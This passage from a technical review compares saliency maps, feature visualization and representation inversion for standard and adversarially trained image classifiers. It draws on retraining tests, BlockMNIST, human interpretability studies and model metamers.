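| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |

Training with larger perturbation budgets raised the score on all four datasets. On three other convolutional architectures, at $k$ = 20%, standard training gave about −5, 2 and 1 points, while training at an L-infinity budget of 6/255 gave about 15. The pattern also held for the gradient of the loss, so it doesn't come from the part of the gradient that all the logits share. Without retraining, the results were inconsistent, and standard fully connected networks also passed the test.

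The negative scores are the most surprising result, because they mean a standard network's gradient did worse than no information at all. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that a standard transformer had its largest gradients in flat areas of the image, which suggests a reason. If convolutional networks behave similarly, keeping the pixels with the largest gradients would preserve flat areas such as sky and discard the outlines.

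### What the new network can learn instead

Retraining replaces the network the map was supposed to explain. Suppose either of two patches in every image is enough to predict the label, and the original network uses only the first. A perfect map ranks the first patch highest. When that patch is removed, a new network learns to use the second and loses no accuracy, so the map appears worthless under ROAR. DiffROAR has the same problem, because a new network can reach full accuracy from either patch, and the map therefore scores zero, the same as a random map.

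Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the network they evaluate is not the one the saliency map explains, and Shah and colleagues called this the main limitation of their own method. They rely on evidence that networks with the same architecture tend to learn similar features. That assumption is most doubtful for robust networks, because Shah and colleagues used ordinary training when they retrained on the masked images. They were therefore using a standard network to test which pixels of a robust network's map were informative.

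Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, propose keeping the top-ranked pixels, freezing the original network's hidden layers and retraining only its final classification layer. The test then depends on features the original network computes. It is also about 100 times faster than full retraining when it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes.

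The shape of the mask can also reveal the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of labeling whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, the test blanks it out, and the new network predicts the label from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. Their alternative, ROAD, adds noise to the values that fill the hole so that a network can't easily detect it.

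The same leak could help robust networks in DiffROAR. Their largest gradients follow edges, so the top 5% of pixels may trace the outline of a digit, and a new network could recognize a 7 from that outline even if the pixel values were useless. Shah and colleagues got the same results when they replaced the zeros with random noise, but a network can also learn to detect which pixels are noise. The comparison is safest at $k$ = 50%, where the two masks are negatives of each other, so their shapes contain the same information.

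Retraining tests also give better scores to saliency maps that highlight pixels in clumps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs, without using a network to choose which pixels to remove. A retrained network was 71.0% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered and 28.2% accurate when they formed a single rectangle. Blurring a saliency map makes its mask clumpier and cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

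This bias may explain the exception that Kim and colleagues found. They describe the gradients of L2-trained networks as smooth and those of L-infinity-trained networks as sparse and broken up. Removing a clump of pixels destroys more information than removing scattered ones, but keeping a clump preserves less. Smooth maps should therefore do well on remove-and-retrain (ROAR) and badly on keep-and-retrain, which is roughly what happened. So part of the apparent gain from L2 training under ROAR may come from smoother maps. DiffROAR only keeps pixels, so clumping probably puts robust networks at a disadvantage there, at least when $k$ is small.

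### BlockMNIST

Retraining can't show what the original network used, so Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST, a dataset that leaves little doubt about what a network uses. Each image has two squares of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One square contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines unrelated to the label. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

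Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, which they could do only by using the digit. When Shah and colleagues blanked out the line pattern, almost no predictions changed. A map that highlights the line pattern in BlockMNIST therefore misidentifies what determined the prediction. Localization scores on photographs don't come with this kind of check on what the network used.

The gradients of the standard networks highlighted both the digit and the uninformative square, while those of networks trained against L2 attacks highlighted only the digit. The same difference appeared with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits. Shah and colleagues also found it when they counted how many of the highest-ranked pixels fell in the uninformative square.

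They suspected that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained standard networks on a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. The gradients highlighted only the digit. These networks were about 55% accurate when the digit was moved to the bottom, so they had learned to use only the top of the image.

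On standard networks, five other attribution methods also highlighted the uninformative square: Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and a sliding patch. On robust networks, only layer-wise relevance propagation still did, and only on the ResNet-18. Shah and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, which performed very well on localization.

### Why the gradient leaks

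A simplified version of the dataset shows how this happens. Each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1 and equals the label, and the other nine are zero. A network could classify every input correctly by adding up the first five numbers, but the gradient of that sum is 1 at all five positions, whichever one contains the signal.

Shah and colleagues proved that standard training can end at this solution. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinitely many units. Earlier work shows that if training converges in this setting, it ends at a classifier with the largest possible margin for its weight size. One such classifier has gradients of equal size at every position where the signal can occur and zero gradient elsewhere. The theorem shows only that this classifier exists, but standard networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved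 the same way in experiments.

For adversarial training they have a conjecture instead of a proof. Up to scale, the conjectured classifier is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\phi(3x_i-1)-\phi(-3x_i-1)\big],$$

where φ is the ReLU function. Each term ignores its number unless the size exceeds one third. The next table compares the two solutions for an input with label +1, before and after an attacker lowers every number by 0.35, the budget in their experiment.

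| Classifier | Positions with non-zero gradient | Score, clean | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first five numbers | 5 | 1 | −0.75 |
| Thresholded sum | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |

The plain sum fails because five small changes add up. The thresholded sum discards nearly all of the attacker's changes at the four empty positions, and for the same reason its gradient there is zero. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained against this attack also had large gradients only at the signal. (The conjecture's constants can't be quite right. Shah and colleagues state it for budgets near 0.5, but on these ten numbers the formula already fails above 0.4. A threshold of one half would fix this.)

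In this example, the standard gradient is an exact derivative, and a small change at an empty position does move the sum. But it is wrong to read the gradient as a list of what determined the answer. That reading is correct for the thresholded sum, because adversarial training has changed how the network responds to weak evidence.

A robust network's cleaner map can correctly show which evidence the network used while omitting other positions where evidence would affect its output. For example, if one of the empty positions changed from 0 to −1, the thresholded score would drop from 2 to 0, but the gradient at that position does not show this.

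### Other tests with planted features

Saliency maps for standard networks don't always highlight uninformative parts of the input. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained a standard ResNet-18 on pairs of photographs in which only one photograph set the label, and its example maps had positive values only on that photograph. This doesn't directly conflict with Shah and colleagues' result, because the network started from pretrained weights and the maps separated positive from negative values, whereas Shah and colleagues used absolute values. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), however, added uninformative features to training images and found that a standard convolutional network's maps highlighted them.

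*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) compared the two kinds of training on synthetic images for which the correct saliency map is known. It reports that a regularized form of adversarial training made a ResNet-34's saliency maps significantly more accurate, with the strongest values along the boundaries of the informative regions. This agrees with the BlockMNIST result and comes from a larger network, but the images are again artificial.

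A planted trigger could bring such tests closer to real photographs. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses networks trained to give a chosen label whenever a small pattern, the trigger, appears. The test replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest with the matching pixels from the original photograph, which has no trigger. If the map is right, this removes the trigger and leaves an ordinary photograph, without grey dots or retraining. Running the test on a standard and a robust network with the same trigger could show whether the BlockMNIST result holds for natural images.

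## Feature visualization and how well people can use it

While a saliency map describes a network's response to one photograph, feature visualization describes one unit inside the network by synthesizing an image that activates it strongly. Researchers have tested, on both a standard and a robust network, whether people can use these synthesized images to predict what a unit responds to.

### Climbing a unit's activation

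The method is also called activation maximization. In a convolutional network a unit is usually a channel, which gives one value for each position in the image, and its activation $a(x)$ is the average of those values. The aim is to find the change δ to a starting image $x_0$ that makes the activation as large as possible:

$$x' = x_0+\arg\max_{\delta}\, a(x_0+\delta)$$

The algorithm has four steps.

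1. Start from random noise, a grey image or a photograph.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the derivative of the activation with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move the image a small step along this gradient.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, or until the activation stops rising.

Feature visualization is almost the same procedure as a PGD attack. The attack raises the loss while keeping changes to the image within a small limit, whereas feature visualization raises one unit's activation with no limit on how far the image can change. On a standard network, the activation is easy to raise, but the resulting image often looks like static or still looks like the starting image.

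This can happen even when a unit behaves sensibly on photographs. Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 pixel values that form a stripe, each with weight 1, and another 100,000 values spread over the whole image, whose weights alternate between +0.5 and −0.5 in a fine checkerboard. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so the checkerboard terms nearly cancel and the activation depends mainly on the stripe. But a gradient step changes each pixel value in proportion to its weight. The stripe then contributes 1,000 × 1² = 1,000 to the increase in activation, and the checkerboard contributes 100,000 × 0.5² = 25,000, or about 96% of the total.

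The picture accurately shows that a checkerboard activates the unit, but it is a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs, which almost never contain such a pattern.

### Jitter, smoothing and learned priors

Researchers found several ways to reduce the static. Random jitter shifts the image by a few pixels before each step, and random rotation turns it slightly, so only patterns that tolerate small movements build up. In the example, a shift of one pixel swaps the positive and negative weights, so over many steps the checkerboard cancels out and the stripe remains, a little blurred.

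Frequency penalties lower the objective when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and blurring the image or the gradient between steps has a similar effect. Learned image priors are a stronger constraint. The algorithm adjusts the input to a second network that generates realistic images, instead of adjusting the pixels directly, so every candidate looks roughly like a photograph.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues object in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) that all these remedies add information about what makes an image look good. This makes it hard to tell which parts of a picture come from the network and which from the remedy. The remedy may also suppress something the network uses. In the example, jitter hides the checkerboard, which an attacker could exploit.

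The remedies also work less well in the last hidden layer, just before classification. In a 2017 article, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used several of them on GoogLeNet and wrote that the units in this layer did not seem to match meaningful ideas. Engstrom and colleagues tried jitter and rotation on a standard VGG16, the architecture they thought gave the best pictures. The images improved, but the researchers still judged them much harder to recognize than those from a robust network with no remedy.

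### Plain gradient ascent on robust networks

Engstrom and colleagues trained a standard and a robust ResNet-50 on a reduced version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes, using an L2 budget of 3 for the robust one. The standard network had 98.0% accuracy on clean images and 4.7% under attack, while the robust one had 92.4% and 81.9%. They then maximized units in the last hidden layer by plain gradient ascent, with 200 steps of size 1. Their limit of 1,000 on the total L2 change had no effect, because two images of 224 by 224 pixels are at most 388 apart.

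On the robust network this produced patterns that people could recognize. The same unit gave the same kind of pattern whether the algorithm started from noise or from various photographs. Engstrom and colleagues also looked up the test photographs that activated a unit most strongly and found the same pattern in them. They report nearly identical results on full ImageNet, even though the robust network is much less accurate there.

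When feature visualization started from a photograph and stopped as soon as the chosen unit was more active than every other unit in the layer, the photograph kept its content but gained the unit's feature. For example, pictures of animals gained stripes or red limbs.

The stripe example suggests why adversarial training would help. An L2 attacker can change the unit's activation by up to the attack budget times the L2 norm of the weights, which is about 161 with the checkerboard and 32 without it. Removing the checkerboard therefore reduces the largest change the attacker can make to about a fifth, and it hardly changes the unit's response to photographs.

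The evidence in this work consists of pictures. Engstrom and colleagues measured the networks' accuracy and, in a separate experiment on reconstructing photographs, distances between representations. They did not count how many units gave recognizable images or ask outsiders what they saw, and they selected some of the units shown in the published examples. The strongest part is the comparison with the photographs that most activate a unit, because it checks the synthesized image against the unit's behaviour on real data.

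They describe robust training as a prior that acts on the network during training, not on the image afterwards. The images therefore reflect the robust network without further retouching, but they don't show what the corresponding units of a standard network do, and a standard network may not have corresponding units.

### Generating images with a classifier

The same gradient ascent can also raise class scores. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran, 2019) used only gradient steps that raise the scores of chosen classes, with one robust classifier per dataset, to generate new images, fill in missing regions, turn one kind of object into another, sharpen low-resolution images and let users edit pictures interactively. Before then, researchers had mostly used specialized generative networks for these tasks.

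This is good evidence that a robust network's class scores depend on a lot of realistic visual structure, but weaker evidence about how the network decides. A convincing synthesized dog has fur, ears and a muzzle, but the picture alone doesn't show which of these the network needs to tell a dog from a cat.

Later work suggests that a classifier may provide useful gradients without the full loss of accuracy that adversarial training can cause. *MAGIC* (2022) synthesizes images with a classifier it calls quasi-robust, which is trained with a small perturbation budget to keep it accurate. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses a robust classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model towards a chosen class, and reports better images than with a standard classifier. The diffusion model supplies much of the realism in these images, so they can't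 be used to show what the classifier has learned.

### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, directly tested how well people understand units, using a task that Borowski and colleagues had introduced for GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw two ImageNet photographs, one that activates a unit very strongly and one that activates it very weakly. They had to pick the one that activates the unit more strongly, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time. They also saw nine reference images that strongly activate the unit and nine that weakly activate it, which were either other photographs or synthesized images.

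The study covered nine networks:

- GoogLeNet, DenseNet-201, WideResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B
- a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one
- a vision transformer, ViT-B
- CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B, trained on images with captions

For each network, the researchers drew 84 units at random, choosing a layer first and then a unit within it. For each combination of network and type of reference image, at least 63 online workers did 40 trials each, so that 30 different people judged every unit. In total, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed checks for attention and speed.

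Earlier researchers had tuned feature visualization mostly for GoogLeNet, so fixed settings would have put the other networks at a disadvantage. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the existing method but adapted two settings to each unit. They ran gradient ascent for at least 2,500 steps and stopped when the gradients no longer shrank. They also adjusted the weight of a term in the objective that rewarded variety among the nine images, in case the unit responds to several different things. They chose the largest weight at which the synthesized images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset, so weak activation could not explain a failure to learn from the images.

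They left out synthesized images for the two transformers because they found no method they trusted. One existing procedure produced intelligible pictures only by adding large-scale noise, and they thought the noise made the procedure a random search for activating images.

With synthesized reference images, people did substantially and significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one. The robust network also significantly outperformed every other network in this condition except GoogLeNet, which the method was designed for. This behavioural test confirms what Engstrom and colleagues had shown in pictures, that adversarial training makes synthesized images more informative to people as well as nicer to look at.

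Photographs were still far more helpful for every network, including the robust one. With photographs as reference images, people answered about 80% of trials correctly across the nine networks, and 83% on the standard ResNet-50. Most differences between networks in this condition were not statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference of 10 percentage points would matter in practice, and they concluded that none of the design choices they compared made a practically relevant difference.

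So the robust ResNet-50's advantage is mainly in the synthesized images. If adversarial training had made the units themselves much easier to understand, people should have done clearly better with photographs too. They had room to improve, since they still got about one trial in five wrong. For finding out what a unit in a standard network responds to, looking at its most activating photographs is better than training a robust network to synthesize images, and it doesn't reduce accuracy.

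The two kinds of reference image also seem to convey different things. If both described the same behaviour, units that people understood well from photographs should be the ones they understood well from synthesized images. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.11 across the units of the standard ResNet-50 and 0.27 across those of the robust one. Three standard networks had higher values, ConvNeXt-B with 0.31, GoogLeNet with 0.37 and WideResNet-50 with 0.46, so the robust network doesn't stand out. (Each score rests on about 30 answers, and this noise lowers all of the correlations somewhat.)

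People were also poor judges of their own understanding when they saw synthesized images. Confident answers were more often correct for almost all networks when people saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw synthesized images.

### What the task rewards

The photographs that people had to choose between came from the same dataset as the photographic reference images, which probably favours photographs over synthesized images for reasons unrelated to understanding. Suppose a unit responds to feathers. Its most activating photographs will mostly show birds, and a participant who concludes that the unit detects birds will pick the right photograph nearly every time. Feature visualization is supposed to prevent this mistake by showing the feathers without the rest of the bird or the background. The task doesn't measure this advantage, since "bird" and "feathers" usually lead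 to the same answer.

An earlier 2021 experiment by Zimmermann, Borowski and others partly addresses this objection. Participants predicted how covering up part of a photograph would change a unit's activation, which requires some idea of which part affects the unit. Synthesized images helped, but no more than photographs did. The experiment used GoogLeNet, so the result could differ for a robust network, whose synthesized images are clearer.

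Choosing between two extreme photographs is also easy. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment, replacing the query photographs that activated a unit most strongly with ones from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of its activation, and making the weakly activating ones less extreme to match. The 99th percentile is still a strong response, since only about 12,800 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs exceed it. Even at this level, scores with photographic reference images dropped sharply, and scores with synthesized images fell close to chance. Units that people had understood well in the easy version did not reliably remain understandable.

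The harder versions could have been unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its highest activations and to something else at moderate ones. The researchers examined the distribution of activations for 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single smooth peak with a tapering tail and no sign of a second mode. This doesn't fully rule out units that respond to two kinds of content, because the activations for each kind can overlap.

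They ran the harder versions only on the standard ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50, so nobody knows whether the robust network keeps its advantage on them. This gap is serious because a unit's activation is almost always well below its maximum, and an explanation that covers only the extremes is of little help in understanding how the network classifies an ordinary photograph.

### Solving the task by elimination

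A participant can also get a trial right without understanding what activates the unit. If the weakly activating reference images all show corn, and one of the two query photographs shows corn, the other must be the answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this matters by replacing the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which carry almost no information about what activates it.

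People should then have been right half the time, but they were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials on the standard ResNet-50 and in 53.6% of 1,840 trials on a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. The ResNet's original score of 83% is higher than the transformer's 80%, but it is only 23 points above what people achieved by elimination, compared with about 26 points for the transformer.

The same problem could affect the comparison between robust and standard networks, for which no such baseline exists. In the synthetic condition, gradient ascent or descent produces both the strongly and the weakly activating reference images, and adversarial training should make both clearer. Part of the robust network's advantage may therefore come from people recognizing what a unit does not respond to. That would still be information about the unit, but less than one would infer from the score.

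Colin and colleagues replaced the two-image choice with two other tasks. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The 377 participants whose data passed the checks saw a synthesized image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heat maps showing where it was active in those photographs. The features came from sparse autoencoders instead of single units.

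None of the six networks in this study was adversarially trained. All six were vision transformers, two of them trained on labelled images and four of them large general-purpose models. Because participants saw synthesized images, photographs and heat maps together, the study can't show how much each contributed. But the tasks would work well for comparing robust and standard networks, and the synthesized images were made with MACO, a newer method that works on transformers.

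Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features (3.68 on a five-point scale), but those features were the hardest to locate among the six networks. Recognizable images from robust networks could produce the same misplaced confidence, but no one has tested this.

### Images that mislead

The experiments above measure how much people learn on average, but a synthesized image can also be completely wrong about a unit's ordinary behaviour. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that feature visualizations can mislead and are not guaranteed to be reliable.

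It is easy to construct a unit with this problem. Let

$$a(x)=\big(1-s(x)\big)\,f(x)+s(x)\,g(x),$$

where $s(x)$ is close to 0 for photographs and close to 1 for the strange images that gradient ascent produces. On every photograph the unit computes $f$, which might respond to dogs. If $g$ can reach higher values than $f$, gradient ascent tends to end up where $s$ is 1, and the picture shows whatever maximizes $g$, which might be a flower. Someone who wanted to hide the purpose of a unit could build such a switch on purpose. A milder version could arise by accident, because ordinary training never constrains how a unit responds to images unlike the training data.

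Adversarial training doesn't rule this out. It constrains the network only within a small distance of real images, an L2 distance of 3 in most of these experiments. Engstrom and colleagues took 200 steps of length 1, so their images could end up dozens of times further away. Their pictures, and the attacks with large perturbations by Tsipras and colleagues, indicate that the effects of adversarial training reach well beyond the training distance. But this evidence comes from particular networks that nobody had tampered with, so it gives no assurance against a switch that someone has added deliberately.

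Comparing the synthesized image with the photographs that activate the unit most, as Engstrom and colleagues did, would reveal the switch in the example. But the photographs already show dogs, so the synthesized image would add information only if it isolated which part of the dog matters. Nobody has tested whether synthesized images can do this for robust networks.

### Automated scores and the role of accuracy

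Human experiments are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity fitted to human judgements. For each query photograph $q$, the program computes the average similarity to the strongly activating reference images, $s(q,E^+)$, and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones:

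$$\Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-)$$

If $q^+$ is the photograph that activates the unit more and $q^-$ is the other, the probability of a correct choice is

$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big),$$

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α is a constant that the researchers fitted to 5% of the units with human scores. The final score averages $p$ over 20 trials per unit.

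The score correlated with human results at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units. For single units, noise in the human answers limits any method to about 0.82. The score also predicted new results. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of two networks, and 236 new participants found the high-scoring units much easier than the low-scoring ones.

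They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as reference images. Network averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. The networks included a robust ResNet-50, but they compared networks only by accuracy and layers by type, depth and width, without separating robust networks from standard ones. The score also works with synthesized reference images, where its correlation with human results across networks was 0.95. A comparison of many robust and standard networks would therefore be easy to run, but none seems to exist yet, and the human evidence still comes from a single robust network.

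More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Scores also fell as accuracy rose during the training of a single network. A standard ResNet-50, trained for 100 passes over the data, jumped to an average score of about 0.93 after the first pass and then declined. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognize.

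This complicates the one clear success of robust networks. In the human experiment, too, scores with synthesized images declined as accuracy rose, and the two networks that did best, GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50, are less accurate than the standard ResNet-50. Part of the advantage may come from the simpler features of a weaker classifier rather than from robustness. A fairer comparison would use a standard ResNet-50 stopped early in training, when its accuracy matches that of the robust one. If people still did better with the robust network's synthesized images, lower accuracy could not explain the difference.

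## Reconstructing images from internal representations

Feature visualization targets a single unit, whereas representation inversion uses all of a layer's activations. It records them for one photograph, called the target, and searches for another image that produces the same activations. The layer's activations do not encode any visible difference between the two images. If a feature appears in every reconstruction, wherever the search starts, the activations do encode it.

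If $R(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$, the search starts from an image $x_1$ and looks for the change δ that brings its representation closest to that of the target $x_2$:

$$x_1' = x_1+\arg\min_{\delta}\,\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

Many images can have the same representation. The last hidden layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations, while the input image has 150,528 pixel values. The search for an image that matches the target image's representation follows gradients from a starting image and tends to stop at a nearby match, which may look nothing like the target.

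The stripe unit from the discussion of feature visualization, with its 1,000 stripe weights of 1 and 100,000 checkerboard weights of ±0.5, shows how this happens. Suppose its activation is 520 higher for the target than for the starting image. Gradient steps close this gap by changing the stripe's values by 0.02 and the checkerboard's by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. The activation then matches, but the picture still looks like the starting image. Without the checkerboard weights, the stripe's values have to change by 0.52, which makes the stripe plainly visible and increases the L2 length of the change from 3.2 to 16.4.

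### Inverting the last hidden layer

Engstrom and colleagues found the same contrast between their standard and robust ResNet-50 networks. They started with another test photograph or Gaussian noise and changed it over 10,000 gradient steps to match the target image's representation in the last hidden layer. They used no regularizer (an extra term that favours some images over others). With the robust network, results from different starting images resembled the target in its main features, though not in every detail. With the standard network, the result often still looked like the starting image, even though its representation was close to the target's.

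They then limited how far the image could move from its starting point. A small change to the image was enough to bring its representation in the standard network close to the target's. For the robust network, the limit had to be far larger than the L2 budget of 3 used in training. The curve of these distances is their only measurement of the inversions, and it doesn't show whether the images look alike, which they judged by eye.

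The robust network also gave recognizable reconstructions of ImageNet photographs from outside its nine animal classes, and of structured random patterns. Its last hidden layer must therefore keep a lot of information that the network doesn't need to assign its labels. An inversion can't show which of this information the classifier uses. If a reconstruction shows a dog on grass, the layer has kept the grass, but the classifier may or may not use it.

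Another way to invert a layer is to train a second network, a decoder, to turn representations back into images. Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) used a simple decoder in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* and got better reconstructions from a robust network than from standard ones. This suggests image information is easier to recover from robust representations. But a decoder also learns what photographs usually look like, so it may fill in details the layer has lost.

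### Asking people to recognize the reconstructions

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tests whether people can recognize reconstructed images, rather than relying on the researchers' own inspection. A model metamer is an image synthesized to produce nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen stage of a network. In a feedforward network, two images that match at one stage also match at every later stage, including the output. If people can't recognize the metamer, the network ignores differences that matter to people.

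Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as "dog" and "chair". They started from noise, took 24,000 gradient steps and used no regularizer in the main experiments. To count as a metamer, an image had to meet two conditions:

- its activations had to match the photograph's better than those of random pairs of training images, on three measures of similarity
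- the network had to give it the same one of the 16 labels as the photograph

Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. They then chose one of the 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They recognized at least about 89% of the natural photographs.

For all ten standard networks, recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The decline occurred even for the five networks trained on datasets larger than ImageNet. Networks trained without labels showed much the same pattern.

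People recognized metamers from each of five adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and AlexNet significantly more often than metamers from the standard versions (p < 0.0001). Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect, so training on altered images is not enough by itself. Feather and colleagues also trained speech recognition networks adversarially, and in most cases people identified the words in their metamers more often than in those from standard networks.

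For every network, people still recognized late-stage metamers much less often than natural photographs. Even these scores overstate how well people recognized the metamers, because they chose from only 16 options, and a vague outline may be enough to tell a knife from an elephant.

Passing the test also doesn't show that a network sorts images as people do. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that simply copied its input would pass, because its metamers would be identical to the photographs. Failing the test does show that a network ignores things people rely on.

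### Robustness and recognition can come apart

A network can be robust without having metamers that people recognize, and vice versa. Robustness means that the network gives an image the same label after a change that people don't notice. Recognizable metamers require roughly the reverse, that people give an image the same label after a change that doesn't affect the network's activations.

Across 26 vision models, robustness and the recognizability of final-stage metamers had a rank correlation of 0.73, but most of that correlation came from the difference between adversarially trained models and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognized one version's metamers much more often. That version blurs its activations slightly before reducing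 their resolution, which prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones. So a more robust network won't necessarily give more recognizable reconstructions.

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks. The other networks generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers from the standard ResNet-50, but recognized more of the metamers from its adversarially trained versions. People and other networks tended to recognize the same metamers. Much of what a standard network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network, and adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

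### How the regularizer changes the result

Earlier researchers had recovered recognizable images from late layers of standard networks, which seems to contradict these findings. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, trace the conflict mainly to the regularizer. With a regularizer $\mathcal R$ of strength λ, the search minimizes

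$$\frac{\|R(x_2)-R(x)\|_2}{\|R(x_2)\|_2}+\lambda\,\mathcal R(x) .$$

They compared three versions. The first had no regularizer. The second, human-leaning version favoured natural-looking images, here by requiring the representations to still match after random changes of colour, scale and rotation. The third, adversarial version pushed the image to look as different from the target as possible while keeping its representation close to the target's.

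A regularizer can hide a difference between networks, much as jitter hid the stripe unit's checkerboard. If the regularizer penalizes fine patterns, the standard unit and a unit without the checkerboard weights both produce a stripe.

An adversarial regularizer can hide the difference in the opposite way. The unit without the checkerboard depends on only 1,000 pixel values, so the search can draw a bicycle in the others without changing the activation. Real layers leave similar freedom. A layer with 2,048 activations and an input of 150,528 pixel values has at least 148,480 independent directions in which a tiny change to the image has no first-order effect on the layer.

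Nanda and colleagues scored each network by the percentage of reconstructions that were closer to the target than to the noise the search started from. They measured closeness with LPIPS, a similarity measure that uses the layers of a trained network. In each pair below, the standard network comes first.

| Dataset and architecture | No regularizer, standard / robust | Human-leaning, standard / robust | Adversarial, standard / robust |
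|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0 / 42.0 | 17.0 / 46.8 | 0 / 0.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0 / 51.0 | 16.3 / 45.8 | 0 / 14.0 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0 / 55.5 | 0 / 55.5 | 0 / 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0 / 63.3 | 21.1 / 79.0 | 1.3 / 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0 / 0.3 | 21.9 / 41.4 | 0 / 1.0 |

The human-leaning regularizer narrows the gap for the ImageNet ResNet-50 from 51 points to about 30. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, it creates a gap of almost 20 points where there was practically none. The adversarial regularizer removes most of the robust networks' advantage. The 14% for the robust ResNet-50 also depends on the starting noise. It fell to 3.5%, the same as for the standard network, when the search started from fainter noise.

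LPIPS ranks networks much as people do but gives unreliable percentages. Nanda and colleagues also asked people whether images reconstructed without a regularizer looked more like the target or the starting noise. People chose the target 99.5% of the time for the robust ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 5.3% for the standard network. When matching reconstructions to three very similar photographs, they were right 97.1% of the time for the robust network, compared with about 33% expected from guessing.

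These scores are much higher than we would expect from Feather and colleagues' results, but the task was easier. Participants had the target in front of them and didn't have to name an object they had seen for a third of a second.

The adversarial result is less certain than the others because no people judged those images. The regularizer increases the LPIPS distance from the target, and LPIPS is also used to score the images. LPIPS is itself vulnerable to adversarial examples, so the search may partly have found images that LPIPS scores as different but that don't look different to people. This can't be the whole explanation, because the published examples for the robust ResNet-50 look nothing like their targets. A regularizer can also make it harder to match the target's representation, and Feather and colleagues found that even smoothness terms tended to make the match worse. An image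 that looks wrong therefore counts against a network only if its representation is still close to the target's.

### What remains of the robust networks' advantage

Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without a regularizer, which avoids adding outside assumptions about what images should look like. The results still depend on where the search starts and how it moves. Every network has at least one perfectly recognizable match, the target image itself, but the search may find a different one. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to find images that leave a network's response unchanged. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognized these images far more often than they recognized metamers made with gradients. The noise in a standard network's inversions is therefore partly a result of using gradients.

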